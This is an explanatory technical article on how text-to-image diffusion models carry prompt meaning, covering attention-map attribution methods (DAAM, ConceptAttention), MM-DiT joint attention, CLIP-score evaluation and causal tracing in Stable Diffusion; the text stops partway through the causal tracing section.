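# How text-to-image diffusion models route the meaning of a prompt: attention maps, causal tracing and the roles of layers, heads and denoising steps

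## Which parts of a text-to-image model can carry the meaning of a prompt?

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes the noise over many passes of a neural network, and the prompt guides each pass. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are widely used examples. Their developers released weights to the public, so researchers can study how the prompt guides image generation inside the networks.

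Training, rather than the designers' choices, determines where in a text-to-image model an object or a painting style takes effect. A developer who finds where an artist's style takes effect might remove it without retraining the model, and one who finds which components contribute little might skip them to save computation. Any such search has to start with the parts of the model that the prompt can affect.

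### From words to picture

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 560 prompts of the form "an apple in the style of Van Gogh" to locate knowledge in Stable Diffusion. The prompts paired 80 everyday objects with seven artists or styles. This form lets the object and style vary separately, so Monet can replace Van Gogh while the apple stays.

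A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion v1 takes its encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. This encoder has 12 blocks and always outputs 77 vectors. The eight words of the example fill only a few of those positions, and a start marker and many end markers fill the rest. Information inside the encoder flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so even before image generation begins, a word's meaning can end up in the vectors of later tokens. In the example, the vector at "Gogh" may contain something about the apple, and the end markers may contain something about the whole sentence, but the vector at "apple" contains nothing about Van Gogh.

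The picture starts as noise in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder that shrinks an image by a factor such as 8 along each side and can expand it again. At that factor, 512 × 512 pixels become a 64 × 64 grid of short vectors, called the latent. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive. The autoencoder handles that detail and leaves objects and composition to the diffusion model. To generate a picture, the program draws a random latent, passes it through the denoising network repeatedly, and decodes the result in a single pass. The decoder never receives the prompt, so the apple and the brushwork must already be in the latent. Some newer models, surveyed in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), drop the autoencoder and denoise pixels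 directly.

The denoising network learns from real images with captions. Training mixes the latent $z_0$ of an image with random noise $\epsilon$ and has the network predict the noise, given the mixture, the caption vectors $c$ and the noise level $t$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

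Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at level $t$. Stable Diffusion 3 and many later models use a straight-line mixture, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, and predict the direction from image to noise, but the caption plays the same role. Neither loss specifies which layer should represent a given concept.

Generation runs this prediction in reverse, over 50 denoising steps in a typical experiment with Stable Diffusion v1. The weights and text vectors stay the same at every step, while the latent and the noise level change. The network's internal activations are discarded after each step, and only the latent passes to the next one (some samplers also keep their last few noise predictions). At the first step the latent is pure noise, so everything about the apple has to come from the text. Later the latent contains a rough apple, which the network can in principle go on refining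 with less help from the prompt. The starting noise does not depend on the prompt, so an experimenter can repeat a run from the same noise, change one thing, and attribute the difference between the two pictures to that change.

Most models also use classifier-free guidance. During training the caption is sometimes blank, so the network learns to denoise without a prompt as well. During generation each step runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions:

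$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which can make images match the prompt better but vary less (*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, 2026). A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Guidance complicates every experiment on the internals of these models, because the visible result of a small internal change depends on the scale. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Qwen-Image, where one manipulation replaced the requested object in some pictures and guidance largely brought it back.

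### How attention moves information

Text reaches the image mainly through attention, an operation in which one position of a network takes in information from others. Each receiving position has a query vector, and each source position has a key vector and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

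The product $QK^T$ holds a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the scaled score for "Gogh" is 2 higher than the one for "the", its weight is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as large. Each receiving position then gets an average of the value vectors, weighted by its own row. The weights show how much came from each token but not what its value vector contained.

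An attention layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned projections for queries, keys and values. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and applies a final linear map to mix them.

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion v1 is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid of image features in stages and then enlarges it. Rombach and colleagues gave it cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the image features and the keys and values come from the text encoder. Basu and colleagues list 70 layers in this U-Net: 26 on the way down, 5 in the middle and 39 on the way up. These include 16 cross-attention layers, 16 self-attention layers (which pass information between image positions), 16 feed-forward layers and 22 convolutional blocks. Only the cross-attention layers take input from the text encoder. The other 54 can carry the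 prompt's content only after cross-attention has added it to the image features.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, or DiT, which cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. That model generated images from class labels, and PixArt-α adapted the design to text. According to *DiT-Air* (2025), each PixArt-α block applies self-attention among the image patches and then cross-attention to fixed text vectors. As in the U-Net, every layer at every step reads the same output of the text encoder, so the vector at "apple" is the same in the first layer and the last.

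Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, gave up fixed text. Their architecture, MM-DiT, became the basis of Stable Diffusion 3. It places text tokens and image tokens in one sequence, and every token can attend to every other. The two kinds of token keep separate weights. With $X_T$ for the text tokens and $X_I$ for the image tokens, the queries are

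$$Q = \text{Concat}(X_T W_Q^{T},\; X_I W_Q^{I})$$

where the superscripts $T$ and $I$ mark text and image weights, and the keys and values follow the same pattern. In a comparison on the same training data, MM-DiT clearly outperformed both a DiT with cross-attention and a plain DiT that used one set of weights for all tokens. The design has lasted. *TIDE* (2026) describes it as the choice of most current state-of-the-art models, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) still pairs an MM-DiT with an autoencoder and a language model that also processes images.

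Joint attention changes what a researcher can conclude from a token's position. Its weight matrix has four regions: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. The region where the image attends to text corresponds to the old cross-attention, but the weights no longer have to sum to one over the text alone. On short prompts, the averages that Li and colleagues report imply that image positions in Qwen-Image place a little under a quarter of their attention on text, compared with 100% in a cross-attention layer. The region where text attends to the image has no counterpart in the older design. It lets the text vectors take in information from the picture, and *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the text stream changes at every depth of the network. The vector at "apple" starts from the same value at each denoising step, but after a few blocks a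 researcher can no longer infer its content from its label.

FLUX.1-dev uses separate weights for text and image in its early blocks and shared weights in the later ones. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same layout and about two shared-weight blocks for each block with separate weights. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses the prompt in a second way, besides the 154 token vectors from its text encoders. It condenses the prompt into one summary vector, combines that with the noise level, and uses the result to rescale and shift the activations in every block. According to Esser and colleagues, the summary retains only coarse information, but it still lets the prompt affect the image when an experiment cuts all attention from image to text.

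### What happens between attention layers

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the vector already at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In a DiT block, a learned gate also multiplies each addition and can make a layer's contribution large or nearly zero. Information that an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something overwrites it, so content can be present at a layer that contributed nothing to it. A U-Net has similar additions inside its blocks, and it also has skip connections that carry information from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, bypassing the middle.

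The other main component of a block is the MLP, or feed-forward layer, which consists of two or three linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately, so it cannot move information about the apple from the text to the image. It can change the information already at a position, for instance by turning a vector that represents an artist's name into one that represents thick, curved strokes.

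### The size of the search

A claim about where meaning acts can specify a layer, a head within the layer, a token position and a denoising step. The numbers grow quickly:

| Model | Denoising network | Text positions | Heads with access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | U-Net, 70 layers, 16 of them cross-attention | 77 | 128 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (largest) | MM-DiT, 38 blocks | 154 | 1,444 |
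| Qwen-Image | MM-DiT, 60 blocks | varies with the prompt | 1,440 |

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a denoising network with 20 billion parameters and 24 attention heads per block, and the Qwen-Image figure follows from that head count. The model's text positions include a few template tokens because it wraps each prompt in fixed instructions before its language model encodes it.

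For Stable Diffusion v1, 128 heads, 77 positions and 50 steps make 492,800 combinations. Testing each one separately would take that many pictures for a single prompt and starting noise. Components can also act together, and Qwen-Image has more than a million pairs of heads. No experiment tests all the possibilities, so each one simplifies the problem. Basu and colleagues changed one layer at a time, at every denoising step. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, worked on single heads, again at all steps and for all the words of the prompt together. Li and colleagues ran one series of tests on a version of Qwen-Image that can produce a picture in a single step, so there were no separate steps to compare. Findings that seem to disagree sometimes come from experiments that simplified the problem in different ways.

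### Three meanings of "the style is in layer 8"

The claim that a picture's style is in layer 8 may mean that the style can be read from that layer's activations. To test this, one records the activations for many pictures and trains a small classifier on them to tell Van Gogh from Monet. Success shows that the information is available at layer 8. It is only weak evidence that the style is located there, because the residual stream carries information onward and the same classifier would probably succeed at layers 9 and 10.

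The report may instead mean that the output depends on layer 8. We can test this by altering the layer's activation during a run and looking at the picture. Removing the activation shows whether the model needs it, while inserting it into a run that lacks the style shows whether it is enough to produce the style. These two tests can give different results. If two layers carry copies of the same content, removing only one copy changes nothing, but inserting one may restore the style.

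The strongest interpretation is that the weights of layer 8 store the style, meaning that they hold the learned association between a painter's name and a way of painting. Evidence for this has to involve the weights, because they stay the same across prompts, while the model recomputes its activations in each run. If layer 8 stores Van Gogh's style, changing its weights should change how the model paints a Van Gogh however the prompt is worded, and changing the weights of other layers should not.

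The literature often treats evidence that a layer's activation carries content as evidence that the layer's weights store it. Basu and colleagues describe layers of the U-Net as storing knowledge about style or objects, based on causal tracing, a method that damages the prompt and then restores one layer's activation from an undamaged run. The restored activation includes what the text encoder and earlier layers contributed. A successful restoration therefore shows that the activation is enough to bring the content back, but not whether the layer's weights produced that content or the layer received it from earlier in the model.

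### Observation and intervention

Researchers can observe a run without changing it, by reading attention weights or using classifiers, or they can intervene by altering an activation. Observation takes little compute, since one run yields the attention weights of all heads at all steps. Many studies use it to decide where to intervene, though how well it predicts the effect of the intervention varies.

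Park and colleagues found good agreement between the concepts a head matched and the effect of weakening it. Across 2,100 generated images, they counted how often each of 34 visual concepts, such as material or animals, was the best match for each of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion v1. They used these counts as scores and weakened the heads one after another by multiplying their attention weights for the prompt's words by −2. In a picture of a copper object, the look of copper disappeared once they had weakened the 11 heads with the highest scores for material. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads, it stayed visible until they had weakened 71. Averages over larger sets of images followed the same pattern.

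Li and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen-Image. They copied heads from a run for "A banana" into a run for "An apple". The apple did not become a banana when they started with the heads that attend most to the words of the prompt, but it did when they started with the heads that attend least, after copying only about 18% of the 1,440 heads. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in architecture, measure of relevance and manipulation. Together, they show that attention to a word is not a general substitute for an intervention.

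Interventions can also be hard to interpret because they create conditions that never occur in ordinary use, such as an attention weight of −2 times its normal value or a run assembled from two prompts. If the picture changes, the component may have carried the content, or the intervention may have pushed later layers into a state that did not occur in training. Control conditions, such as the reversed order in both of these studies or a random choice of heads, help to distinguish between these explanations.

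### What the CLIP score measures

To judge whether the apple and the style are still there after an intervention, most studies use the CLIP score when they have thousands of pictures to check. CLIP turns the picture and a text into one vector each, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. For each layer, Basu and colleagues computed the score between the restored picture and the original caption. To set a threshold, they had people judge a sample of 10 prompts per attribute and used the lowest average score among the layers that people had accepted.

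The score ranks pictures well when they differ in one obvious respect, but its useful range is narrow. When Basu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion to remove 50 artists' styles, the average score between the pictures and the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The score also depends on which text the picture is compared with. A plain photograph of an apple partly matches the caption "an apple in the style of Van Gogh" because it shows an apple, so a test for style should use the artist's name alone. A low score can mean either that the style disappeared or that the whole picture degraded.

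CLIP is also insensitive to some of what a prompt means. Park and colleagues cite reports that its text encoder treats a sentence much like a bag of words, with little regard for which words belong together. A red apple in a green bowl and a green apple in a red bowl may therefore get almost the same score. Stable Diffusion v1 also uses a CLIP encoder to interpret the prompt, so CLIP scores can miss the same distinctions as the model being tested. No score can help locate an ability that the model lacks, and Basu and colleagues excluded viewpoint and number because the unaltered model so often got them wrong.

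Li and colleagues used two other tools, DINOv3 and GenEval. DINOv3, a network trained only on images, measures how similar two pictures are. It can therefore show how much an intervention changed a picture, but not whether the new picture still fits the prompt. GenEval is a benchmark that checks for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. It can confirm that the apple is present but has no test for artistic style, so CLIP or a person still has to judge the Van Gogh half of the prompt.

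## What do attention maps show about which word shaped which part of the image?

The cross-attention weights that a U-Net gives to a word such as "apple" form a small heat map of the image in each head at each denoising step. With 128 heads and 50 steps, Stable Diffusion v1 produces 6,400 such maps per token in a single run. An attribution map combines them into one map per word. It takes little compute to make, and its bright areas seem to show where the word shaped the image.

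### DAAM: adding up the weights

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, diffusion attentive attribution maps, for Stable Diffusion 2. The method uses attention weights from the run that made the image, which avoids the problems with two standard ways they had considered to trace a network's output back to its input. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel through all the steps, and in pilot experiments even minor changes to the prompt produced a very different picture.

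The U-Net's layers work at different resolutions, so their maps differ in size. DAAM enlarges each map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between grid points, and then adds the maps over all heads, layers and steps:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged map of word $k$ from head $\ell$ of layer $i$ at step $t_j$. DAAM turns the heat map into a mask by keeping the pixels where $D_k$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its maximum.

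Suppose an image has 2 × 2 positions, the prompt has the tokens "the", "apple" and "table", and the model has two heads and one denoising step. One head works at full resolution. The other works on a grid shrunk to a single position, so enlarging its map copies the same weights to all four positions. Each cell below lists the weights for "the", "apple" and "table" in that order.

| Image position | Fine head | Coarse head, enlarged | Sum |
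|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.75, **0.90**, 0.35 |
| Top right | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.80, **0.70**, 0.50 |
| Bottom left | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.80, **0.30**, 0.90 |
| Bottom right | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.70, **0.30**, 1.00 |

The bold numbers are the DAAM map of "apple". With $\tau = 0.4$ the cut-off is 0.36, and the mask covers the top row. The map of "table" has a cut-off of 0.40, and its mask covers everything except the top left. The two masks overlap at one position and together cover four, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 25%. The mask of "the" covers the whole picture, although nothing in it corresponds to that word.

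### How well the maps fit the picture

Tang and colleagues compared DAAM's noun maps with hand-drawn outlines. They generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random, which produced odd scenes that were probably absent from the model's training data. For the ordinary captions, the mean IoU (mIoU) between map and outline was 60.7% over all countable nouns at $\tau = 0.4$. A mask of the whole image scored 21.1%. STEGO, a segmentation method trained without labels, scored 53.6%, though DAAM had the advantage of being given the nouns in the prompt. CLIPSeg, which accepts any noun but was trained on labelled segments, scored 71.6%. On the odd scenes, DAAM scored 58.3%.

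Verbs and adjectives don't describe things with a clear outline, so people rated their attention maps by eye. Tang and colleagues sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and had three people judge how well each highlighted area reflected the word. They removed words that any rater found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". These ratings measure only how plausible a map looks. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, a map of "quickly" that highlights a runner's feet would suit "running" just as well.

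They then used the maps to study grammar, with 8,000 pairs of grammatically related words from 1,000 captions. The maps of unrelated words already overlapped with an mIoU of 47.5%, so moderate overlap is weak evidence that two words are related. The maps of two expressions for the same thing overlapped more (66.6%), and those of nouns joined by "and" overlapped less (38.2%). Some relations were asymmetric. For example, about 76% of the map of a verb's object lay inside the verb's map, but only 46% of the verb's map lay inside the object's, which makes sense if a verb describes a whole scene. Adjective maps tended to be broader than those of the nouns they described, which is surprising because one would expect the map of "rusty" to stay within the shovel it describes.

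Stable Diffusion is less likely to draw both objects in a prompt when the attention maps for their nouns overlap heavily. In a test of 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", it drew both objects 52% of the time when they belonged to the same category and 61% when they did not. The maps of similar nouns overlapped twice as much (46.7% against 22.9%). Accuracy was between 72% and 78% for pairs with little overlap and between 10% and 36% for pairs with a lot. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) likewise links wrongly overlapping maps to missing objects. The correlation is strong enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether the overlap causes the failures or results from them. If the model draws one animal that is half giraffe and half zebra, the maps for both words will cover it, whatever caused the mixture.

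### ConceptAttention: comparing outputs instead of weights

In an MM-DiT, the text vectors change from block to block, and raw attention maps exist only for words in the prompt. Adding another word to map it would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solves this for FLUX with extra text tokens that attend to the image tokens without affecting them.

The user chooses a few one-token concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder T5 turns each into a vector. In every block with separate text and image weights, the concepts go through the same projections as the prompt's tokens. Their queries $q_c$ then attend to the image patches and to one another:

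$$o_c = \text{softmax}\big(q_c\,[k_x, k_c]^T\big)\,[v_x, v_c]$$

where $k$ and $v$ are keys and values, and the subscripts $x$ and $c$ mark image and concepts. The image and the prompt attend only to each other, exactly as in an ordinary run. Each concept vector also passes through the block's remaining text layers, so that the next block receives the kind of input it expects. The map compares the output of attention at each image patch, $o_x$, with the output for each concept:

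$$\phi = \text{softmax}\big(o_x\, o_c^{T}\big)$$

The softmax makes the concepts compete for every patch, and averaging $\phi$ over blocks gives the final map.

Helbling and colleagues tested this choice on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object. Maps from attention outputs reached an mIoU of 71.0%, against 59.9% for maps from attention weights and 29.7% for maps from the value vectors alone. Outputs probably do better because a weight compares one query with one key, while an output combines information from many places. The output for "dog" is largely an average of the values at patches that look like a dog. A patch at the tip of the tail also attends to the rest of the animal, so its output is a similar average, even if the patch alone would match the word poorly. One ablation supports this explanation. The score dropped to 34.9% when the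 concepts could not attend to the image, and to 62.0% when they could attend to the image but not to one another.

Helbling and colleagues compared ConceptAttention with eleven other methods, including DAAM and the attention maps of DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3. In *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) repeated much of the comparison with ConceptAttention on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and obtained far higher scores for DAAM. ConceptAttention's margin over DAAM held up better on one dataset than on the other. The table lists mIoU in per cent from both studies. PascalVOC here means the dataset's photographs with a single labelled class.

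| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation, 2025 study | PascalVOC, 2025 study | ImageNet-Segmentation, 2026 study | PascalVOC, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | – | – |
| ConceptAttention, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | – | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Attention weights, FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | – | – |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | 69.1 | 62.6 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
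| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 72.1 | 63.3 |

DAAM's score on Stable Diffusion 2 went from 47.6% to 72.1% on the same dataset, so implementation details can matter more than the choice of method. ConceptAttention still clearly leads on PascalVOC. It also did best in the 2025 study on photographs containing several classes, scoring 51.4% against 27.0% for FLUX's attention weights and 11.0% for DAAM.

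ConceptAttention succeeds partly because concepts compete with each other. In Zhang and Zhang's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, its score fell from 72.0% to 55.2% when it was given only the object's name, without background words such as "grass" or "sky". Separating similar objects is harder. On 1,272 images that each contain two or three similar things, such as a lion and a tiger, 26% of the ConceptAttention response within the labelled objects fell on the wrong one, compared with 44% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2. *Seg4Diff* (2025), which selects MM-DiT blocks whose attention weights align well with objects, had only 19% on the wrong object, so well-chosen weights can still compete with outputs.

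The brightest point of an attention map is a more reliable guide to an object's location than the map's extent. Zhang and Zhang found that the peak of the attention from concept to image lay inside the right object in 90% of cases. Their method keeps only that point and spreads it to patches with similar patterns of self-attention. This cut the response on the wrong object to 12%.

### What a weight leaves out

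All these tests ask whether a map lands on the object that the word names. The question of which word shaped the object is a different one, and the arithmetic of attention already separates the two. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the layer's final linear map. A token with a large weight and a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. They proposed measuring the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of the weight alone. In the language model BERT, the marker that separates two passages receives a great deal of attention, but its vectors are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). This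 fits an earlier finding that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions.

The same thing could happen in the apple example. The coarse head gives "the" a weight of 0.5 and "apple" 0.2. If their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2, the contributions have lengths 0.05 and 0.4. "Apple" then contributes eight times as much as "the", although its weight in the map is less than half as large.

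In a U-Net, the vector for "apple" is the same at every image position, so within one head the correction makes the whole map stronger or weaker without moving its peak. The correction matters more when comparing two words or adding up heads, because longer vectors should then count for more. Length is still an incomplete measure, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel. It also doesn't distinguish a vector that represents rust from one that represents polished metal.

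An experiment by Tang and colleagues illustrates that last point, although they designed it to study adjectives. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", while forcing the model to reuse all the cross-attention weights from the first prompt. The shovel changed, and the shed also turned grey in one picture and wooden in the other. Since the weights were the same, a DAAM map computed from them would be identical for all three pictures. The differences must have entered through the value vectors. Tang and colleagues tried only three such scenes and judged them by eye, which is enough to show that the same map can accompany visibly different images, but not to measure how often adjectives spread to the background.

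The change in the shed may begin in the text encoder, where the vector at "shed" can already take on some of the meaning of "rusty" or "wooden". A map labelled with one word can then reflect the content of another. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) gives an example from a scene with a carrot and an eggplant. The DAAM-style map for "carrot" highlighted the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot", but highlighted the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot".

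### What averaging hides

DAAM weights every head and layer equally. Given a prompt about a mouse on an office desk, Stable Diffusion v1 wrongly generated both the animal and the computer device, and DAAM highlighted both. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by averaging different groups of heads.

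Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, found that stronger models often don't yield better attention maps when the maps are simply averaged, which suggests that averaged maps don't reliably reflect a model's grasp of images. On a version of the PascalVOC task with several classes per image, PixArt-Sigma scored 45.2%, barely above the much weaker Stable Diffusion v1.5 at 44.3%. Hand-tuned layer weights raised the older model to 51.1%. Meng and colleagues calculated the weights instead. They weighted each head by the dot product of its output with the layer's total output, separately at every pixel, so a head counts for little if the other heads cancel its contribution. They weighted each layer by how closely its self-attention matched the overall similarity between image positions.

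Meng and colleagues also corrected a distortion caused by the softmax. The marker at the start of the prompt often receives most of the attention at a position, and where it receives slightly less, the weights of all the other tokens go up. In one of their examples, "grass" had a higher weight on a cat's face than on the grass itself because the start marker was weaker on the face. They therefore dropped the markers and function words and rescaled the remaining weights at each pixel. With all the corrections, FLUX rose from 55.7% to 70.7%, PixArt-Sigma to 63.6% and Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 60.7%. The stronger models already had the information about where objects are, but the average had obscured it.

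### A good map without any influence

Better aggregation helps attention maps locate objects more accurately, but it doesn't show that a word caused part of the image. ConceptAttention is the clearest example. Its concept tokens cannot affect the image, so deleting "dog" from the list of concepts leaves every pixel unchanged. Helbling and colleagues also ran the segmentation tests on real photographs, which they encoded and partly covered with noise before passing them through FLUX. No prompt had produced the dogs in those photographs. The high scores show that FLUX represents dogs in a way that matches the word "dog", so they are evidence of recognition rather than of a prompt's effect on an image.

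In the raw attention maps that Helbling and colleagues took from FLUX, the queries come from the text and the keys from the image. The weights therefore show how much information each word takes in from each part of the image. A word influences the image through attention in the opposite direction, with queries from the image and keys from the text.

U-Net attention maps can also be computed for words that played no part in generating the image. *BiasMap* (2025), a study of social bias in generated images, uses a technique called OVAM to map concepts that need not appear in the prompt, such as "apple" for a picture whose prompt never mentioned one. If such a map is well placed, the model has matched the word to something in the picture, even though the word had no influence on the picture.

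A word can also affect a region where its attention map is dark. After cross-attention delivers the word's content to one part of the image, self-attention can carry it to another. Or the content may arrive through the end markers, which have their own maps. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a summary vector of the prompt, which has no attention map.

Researchers have therefore begun to combine maps with interventions. Maliha and Hougen, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, record a map for each token in Stable Diffusion and then remove parts of the prompt to check whether the maps are causally faithful. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* reports that suppressing tokens with unusually high attention did not cause the loss that their weights would suggest. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that removing a word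 can change the whole picture, in which case the comparison no longer isolates the region that the word had shaped.

### What the maps remain good for

Attribution maps work best as detectors. They can be used to outline an object without training on labelled outlines, and to identify pictures likely to be wrong. In the giraffe and zebra experiment, high overlap was a good predictor that one of the animals was missing. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from the first denoising steps to predict failures, since scattered attention at that stage tends to precede missing objects and distortions. Predicting a failure early can save computation even if the scattered attention doesn't cause it.

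Maps can also show where to intervene. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for unsafe content while FLUX is still generating the image. Like ConceptAttention, the method uses attention outputs, but it compares each image patch with stored patches from earlier unsafe pictures instead of with a word. It then restricts the flow of information to and from the matching patches. This requires locating the unsafe content as it forms, but not identifying which word or reference image produced it.

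## How does causal tracing work, and what did it find in Stable Diffusion?

Attention maps are recorded during normal runs of the model. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt one word of the prompt, restore a single activation inside the network, and check whether the lost content returns to the image. Language model researchers had adapted the method from causal statistics, and Basu and colleagues then applied it to Stable Diffusion.

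### The indirect effect

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discussed a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery with and without it, and part of that difference comes from the aspirin. A trial that holds everyone's aspirin constant cannot isolate this part, because it blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one. Pearl instead imagined withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. Any change in recovery is then the indirect effect:

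$$\text{IE} = Y\big(x^*, M(x)\big) - Y\big(x^*, M(x^*)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is recovery, $x$ means taking the drug, $x^*$ means not taking it, and $M$ is the amount of aspirin taken as a result of either choice. Statisticians call the aspirin a mediator.

This quantity is hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that neural networks don't have this problem, because researchers can run a network on the same input with and without any intervention. They treated neurons and attention heads in the language model GPT-2 as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13, and this change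 is the total effect. To find the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

### Tracing a fact through GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea to search for facts, and called their version causal tracing. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In a clean run they saved every activation. In a corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer, with a spread three times that of ordinary word vectors. In the last run they kept the noise but reset one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value and let the rest of the computation follow from it. With $P$ for the probability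 of the right answer, the two effects are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The undamaged name corresponds to the drug and the restored activation to the aspirin.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

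Meng and colleagues also tested how a restored activation affects the rest of the network. They froze the MLP layers at the subject's last token in their corrupted state, so that the restored activation could not change what those layers computed. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while freezing attention made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject as they process its last token.

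### Three runs of Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues generated a picture normally from the prompt "an apple in the style of Van Gogh" and saved the activations. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processed them. In the restored run, they kept that noise but, at every denoising step, replaced the activation of one U-Net layer with the one saved from the normal run. They repeated the restored run for each of the 70 layers.

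The text encoder runs only once per picture, so tracing it is simpler. Its 12 blocks contain 24 layers, alternating between self-attention and MLP. Basu and colleagues restored one of these layers at one token, and the U-Net then used the resulting text vectors at all steps.

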